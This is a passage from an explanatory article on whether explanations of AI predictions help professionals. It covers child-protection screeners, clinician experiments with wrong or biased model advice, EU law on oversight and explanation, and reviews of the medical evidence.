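Operators also have to defend their decisions to other people. In Allegheny County, a supervisor must go through an override procedure to close a case with a score of 18 or more without an investigation. Workers also felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. One supervisor wanted to see the factors behind a score, even ones that should not have counted, because knowing the model had used them would help justify an override.

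Hospital staff may face similar pressure from colleagues. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that these tools can become "bargaining chips", because a team will trust data over someone's intuition. In the HIV study, the concern about who would be responsible came mostly from prescribers.

Feature weights can therefore help an operator who already has good reasons to disagree. They can also make it easier to defend a decision that nobody has thought through. Before testing their tool on screeners, Zytek and colleagues tried it on 12 data scientists and social scientists, one of whom used the score to justify closing a case without exploring the factors in detail. A confidence figure could be used in the same way. In the case of the jailed father, the best reason to override the score was that he had no contact with the child. An explanation could only help the worker discover that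 the model had counted him.

### How to work within the time available

The Colorado screeners work in teams and spend five to ten minutes on each case. Most of that goes on reviewing the details, which leaves a minute or two to discuss the decision. Thirteen of them tested a tool that offered several kinds of explanation, using real reports combined with artificial data. After each case, they noted which parts had helped:

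| Part of the tool | Share of 73 case reviews in which it helped |
|---|---|
| SHAP weights for this case | 91.8% |
| Typical features and outcomes of past cases with the same score | 20.5% |
| What-if display | 16.4% |
| Importance of each feature in general | 0% |

These figures show what people liked and had time to read. The researchers did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions. In the pooled experiments on other tasks, feature weights had only a small effect on accuracy. Before the test, the screeners had also rejected a display of similar past cases, because their profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another.

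The list of weights was popular but needed a lot of work. The first version showed more than 400 factors, and the screeners wanted only the important ones, so the final version shows ten unless the user asks for more. Some entries also confused the screeners. Missing birth dates for two parents lowered the predicted risk, and one screener could not see why that would protect a child. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age bands, which could have quite different weights.

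The Colorado model is a linear regression, which Rudin and others would call readable. That was little help to the people using it, because the model has 461 inputs, many designed for a computer. A points card with a few familiar items avoids this problem.

One Allegheny worker suggested an even shorter list, with only the unusual factors that had affected the score, because screeners have already gathered the facts by the time they see the score. Such a list would be a contrastive explanation with the normal case as the foil. Seven of the 14 intensive-care staff likewise wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. One of the Danish psychologists would click past the probability plot only when it was unclear.

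### When operators want an explanation

Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians want explanations mainly when the model disagrees with them. They quote only one participant who said so, and others wanted a breakdown of the risk whether or not they agreed with it. But the child-protection studies offer some support for the conclusion. Seven Allegheny workers saw a design that, when their assessment differed from the score, would highlight factors they might have missed. Six of them found it at least somewhat helpful. When the Colorado teams disagreed with the score, they often ignored it altogether, but one team took another look at a family's history because the score was so high.

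Operators who open explanations only after disagreeing with the model save time, but they won't catch the cases where they and the model make the same mistake. One of the Danish psychologists came to trust the model more because it agreed with the psychologist's own judgement, then wondered whether both might be wrong. Agreement was also the most common reason the Colorado screeners gave for trusting a score. To catch shared mistakes, a hospital would have to prompt doctors to check some of the cases where nothing seemed wrong.

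The need for an explanation also depends on how complex the patient or the decision is, according to six of the 14 intensive-care staff. One nurse contrasted assigning a bed with diagnosing pneumonia in a patient whose symptoms might come from chronic lung disease. Assigning a bed needs little explanation, but in the second case the doctor has to weigh two plausible diagnoses and wants to know which findings distinguish them.

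There is less evidence about seniority. Only two of the 14 said that the need for explanations depends on experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, thought junior staff needed them more because they were still learning. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations also become less important as people get used to a tool. This is a reasonable prediction, but their study could not test it, because they interviewed each person once and none of the participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work. Junior staff may also be less able to tell when an explanation is wrong. In the Colorado study, the data scientists and social scientists, who had no screening experience, said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners.

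What professionals want from an explanation may depend as much on their role as on their seniority. The HIV prescribers wanted help choosing treatment, while support staff were more concerned with coordinating care. Given the same list of reasons, a doctor could check for drug resistance and a case manager could try to find out why a patient had stopped coming.

### What the law requires

European law has separate rules for the people who oversee a system and the people its decisions affect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. It does not require an explanation of every output. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone Article 14 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk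 uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role, and of the main elements of the decision, when an organisation uses a listed system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Its starting date was August 2, 2026, but it may have little effect until the postponed rules apply. Data-protection law already gives people a related right when a decision is automated. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had led to the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which would tell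 her how different data would have changed the result, might be.

That kind of explanation would not be enough for an operator. A parent who learns that four earlier reports raised the family's score can dispute them, but the screener has to read them before deciding, to find out whether four people each saw a different injury or one neighbour complained four times.

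## Experiments with clinicians

Crowd workers who judge beer reviews or house prices have little special knowledge to check a model's reasons against. An emergency doctor has years of training, so a list of feature weights might let her spot a mistake that they would miss. Most of the evidence on trained people comes from medicine, and two of the larger experiments gave clinicians wrong advice to see whether explanations would help them reject it.

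### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, nearly 90 percent of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. A clinician's score for a case was the rating of the drug they chose.

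Each clinician made five drug choices alone and 12 with advice from a simulated model, in random order. The model recommended one of the best drugs in eight cases and a poor one in the other four. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, a note saying only that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. A rule-based explanation gave prescribing rules from two specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

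| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. Wrong advice lowered the average significantly, to 0.299, but right advice did not raise it significantly. Their average over all 12 cases was 0.356, so the advice made almost no difference overall. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the model's first choice.

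Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of features, the only version that was significantly worse than having no advice. Their scores were not significantly lower than with unexplained wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't prove that the list made bad advice more harmful, but there is no sign that it helped. Clinicians did slightly better with the prescribing rules, which they could compare with the recommended drug, although that difference could also be due to chance. They were about equally confident in every condition.

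The clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning also scored lower, felt more confident and rated the advice as more useful. The design may have encouraged caution about the recommendations, because Jacobs and colleagues told participants that each one came from a different model, so nobody could learn how reliable any model was.

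### A biased model for chest X-rays

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that should have made a faulty model easy to recognise. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

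The clinicians assessed two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model, which tended to predict heart failure in overweight patients and whose heatmaps highlighted body fat.

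The clinicians were right in 73.0 percent of their unaided assessments. The table shows how far the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps showed that the biased models were using the wrong parts of the image, but this did not stop clinicians from following the models' predictions. Clinicians' accuracy on the biased predictions was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without them (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points is well short of the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions. The heatmaps also seem to have added about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased models. If clinicians had used them to detect bias, the benefit should have been mainly in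 the biased cases.

The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose illnesses that patients did not have, which lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice that something was wrong.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model used, but not what it inferred from them. A doctor who sees the spine highlighted has to work out that the model may be estimating age. The students in the husky experiment identified the snow, but the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked, whereas Jabbour's participants had to diagnose a patient. Jabbour's result fits the warning by Ghassemi and colleagues that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with individual patients.

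### Lay people, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares lay people and clinicians more directly. In one study, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was harmless or was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model was right about ten of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

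| Change in lay people's accuracy (points) | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. Explanations had the same effect on Bansal's crowd workers when they judged beer reviews.

In the other study, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. They improved most when they saw the prediction without an explanation, and Xu and colleagues report that the physicians were resilient when the model was wrong. The lead author suggests in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model's prediction against it.

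That may be right, but the physicians also had a much harder task. Working alone, they put the correct disease first only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The researchers say the two studies are not directly comparable.

Other results suggest that some training is not enough. In *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 87 optometrists decided on referrals for glaucoma, an eye disease. Their accuracy was 51 percent alone and 60 percent with advice from a model that was 80 percent accurate. Explanations did not improve these decisions, and post-hoc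 explanations increased reliance on wrong advice.

### Insulin doses with edited explanations

A very small experiment on insulin dosing separates the effect of advice from that of its explanation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose doses for 40 patient records. They chose first without AI, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The researchers measured how far each choice was from the dose that three specialists had agreed on.

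| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error was significantly smaller with the explained dose than with no AI, but not significantly smaller than with the dose alone. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone saw the same records three times and the explanations came last.

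Unusually, the explanations used a relative of SHAP that gives weights to pairs of features as well as single ones. Applied to the flu model, this method could have shown that fever and cough reinforce each other. Three doctors then reviewed the explanations, and engineers added penalties for weights that contradicted medical knowledge. The share of explanation items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5 to 74.3 percent.

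One patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original explanation treated this as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense, while the edited one treated it as a reason for a higher dose. However, the penalties applied only to the explanation, not to the model that chose the dose. If that model really had used the patient's blood sugar wrongly, the edit removed the clue that might have led a doctor to reject its advice.

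He and colleagues also tested deliberately faulty explanations on ten records, made by shuffling the features and their weights. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. However, their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and it is reasonable to lose confidence when an explanation makes no sense.

### What explanations cost in time

An explanation that takes a minute to read may be too slow for an emergency department, even if it helps. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' speed and accuracy. Other experiments have measured both time savings and delays.

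In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, the time clinicians took depended on whether they agreed with the tool. Those who agreed took a median of 48 seconds per case without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. Those who disagreed took 61 seconds without an explanation and 84 with one, although this difference was not significant. The study attributes the quick agreement to overreliance. But people also decide faster in easy cases, where they are likely to agree with a good tool, and participants saw the explained cases second, after some practice.

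Explanations can save time by showing a clinician where to look. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists checked images of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The model's predictions made them more accurate, and adding explanations improved accuracy little further but made them faster. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, novices took longer to read each image when they saw predictions alone, and adding explanatory maps reduced some of that extra time. Both results fit Fok and Weld's theory, since a doctor can look at a highlighted spot on a retina and judge it herself.

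*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested explanation formats with twenty-two physicians who worked with a conversational AI. The physicians found decision trees the least demanding format, but they trusted and preferred highlighted text. The study detected no effect of format on accuracy.

### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Two reviews give different impressions of this research. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, are fairly positive about some kinds of explanation. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, find no consistent benefit.

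| | Ud Din and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 51, all on medical imaging | 45, mostly on diagnosis |
| Minimum number of clinicians | None | 30 |
| Comparison required | No | Yes, some factor had to vary or be measured |
| Main result | In several studies, similar cases or medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and objective measures; heatmaps and feature weights mostly improved opinions | Of 13 studies of performance, explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two |

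A third and even more favourable review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), found 53 studies of explanations or confidence displays. Of these, 38 reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. The format mattered in 22 of the 53, and some formats added mental effort or led to overreliance.

Part of the gap comes from what researchers measure. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. A reviewer who counts any favourable outcome would call this a success. Of the 57 studies that measured trust in Strong and colleagues' review, 41 relied mainly on clinicians' self-reports.

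The results also depend on what explained advice is compared with. Explained insulin advice was significantly better than no advice, but not significantly better than advice without an explanation. Haag's meta-analysis found the same pattern on a larger scale. Many of the comparisons in Strong and colleagues' review are between clinicians with AI and clinicians without it, so they can't show what the explanation contributed.

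The share of wrong advice can change the result even if people behave the same way. With the medical students' figures, explanations would raise accuracy by about 3.4 points if the model were right in nine cases out of ten (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6). If it were right only half the time, they would lower accuracy by about 0.15 points. One experiment would show a benefit and the other no effect, although explanations made the students worse at handling wrong advice in both.

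Small samples add noise and may bias the published evidence towards positive results. A study of eight clinicians can detect only a large effect, and researchers may be less inclined to publish a study that small if it finds no effect. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, but they still include such studies. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 studies for having too few participants, nearly five times as many as they kept.

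In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, as they should. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The reviewers conclude that clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Whether seniority protects

Experienced clinicians tend to be more sceptical of AI. In four of the five studies of attitudes that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But if experts accept less advice, right or wrong, the effect on their decisions depends on how good they are without the model. This may be why the studies of performance disagree. Nine found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it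 helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more.

There is less evidence on whether explanations in particular suit one group better. The insulin system improved the accuracy of doctors with one to three years' experience but made little difference to those with at least four. Each group had only four doctors, so one unusual doctor could have produced much of that difference. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone. The size of the improvement had almost no correlation with their experience (−0.08 among the 61 for whom it was calculated). In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts benefited from explanations when the model was uncertain, but non-experts did not.

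### From written cases to real patients

Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time. None gave participants feedback on their performance. A third of the recommendations in Jacobs's study were wrong, and half of the predictions in Jabbour's came from biased models. Few hospitals would tolerate such proportions, so errors should be rarer in practice. That would limit the harm they do but give doctors fewer chances to learn to recognize them.

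The order of events in practice may also differ from that in experiments, since doctors often examine a patient before they see a score. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement, but Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better overall when the advice came first. These findings could both be true if people follow advice more when they see it first, which hurts when the advice is wrong but helps overall if the model is usually right.

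Some researchers have made the setting more realistic without putting patients at risk. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed simulated patients with sepsis, and a nurse then asked them what doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs to give. After answering, they saw an AI's safe or unsafe recommendation with an explanation, and they could keep or change their doses.

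Hospital trials suggest that overreliance is not always the main problem. Jackson and colleagues cite two in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so the AI made no difference to patients' outcomes. A doctor on a ward can also learn things that a written case leaves out, for example by asking the patient's family.
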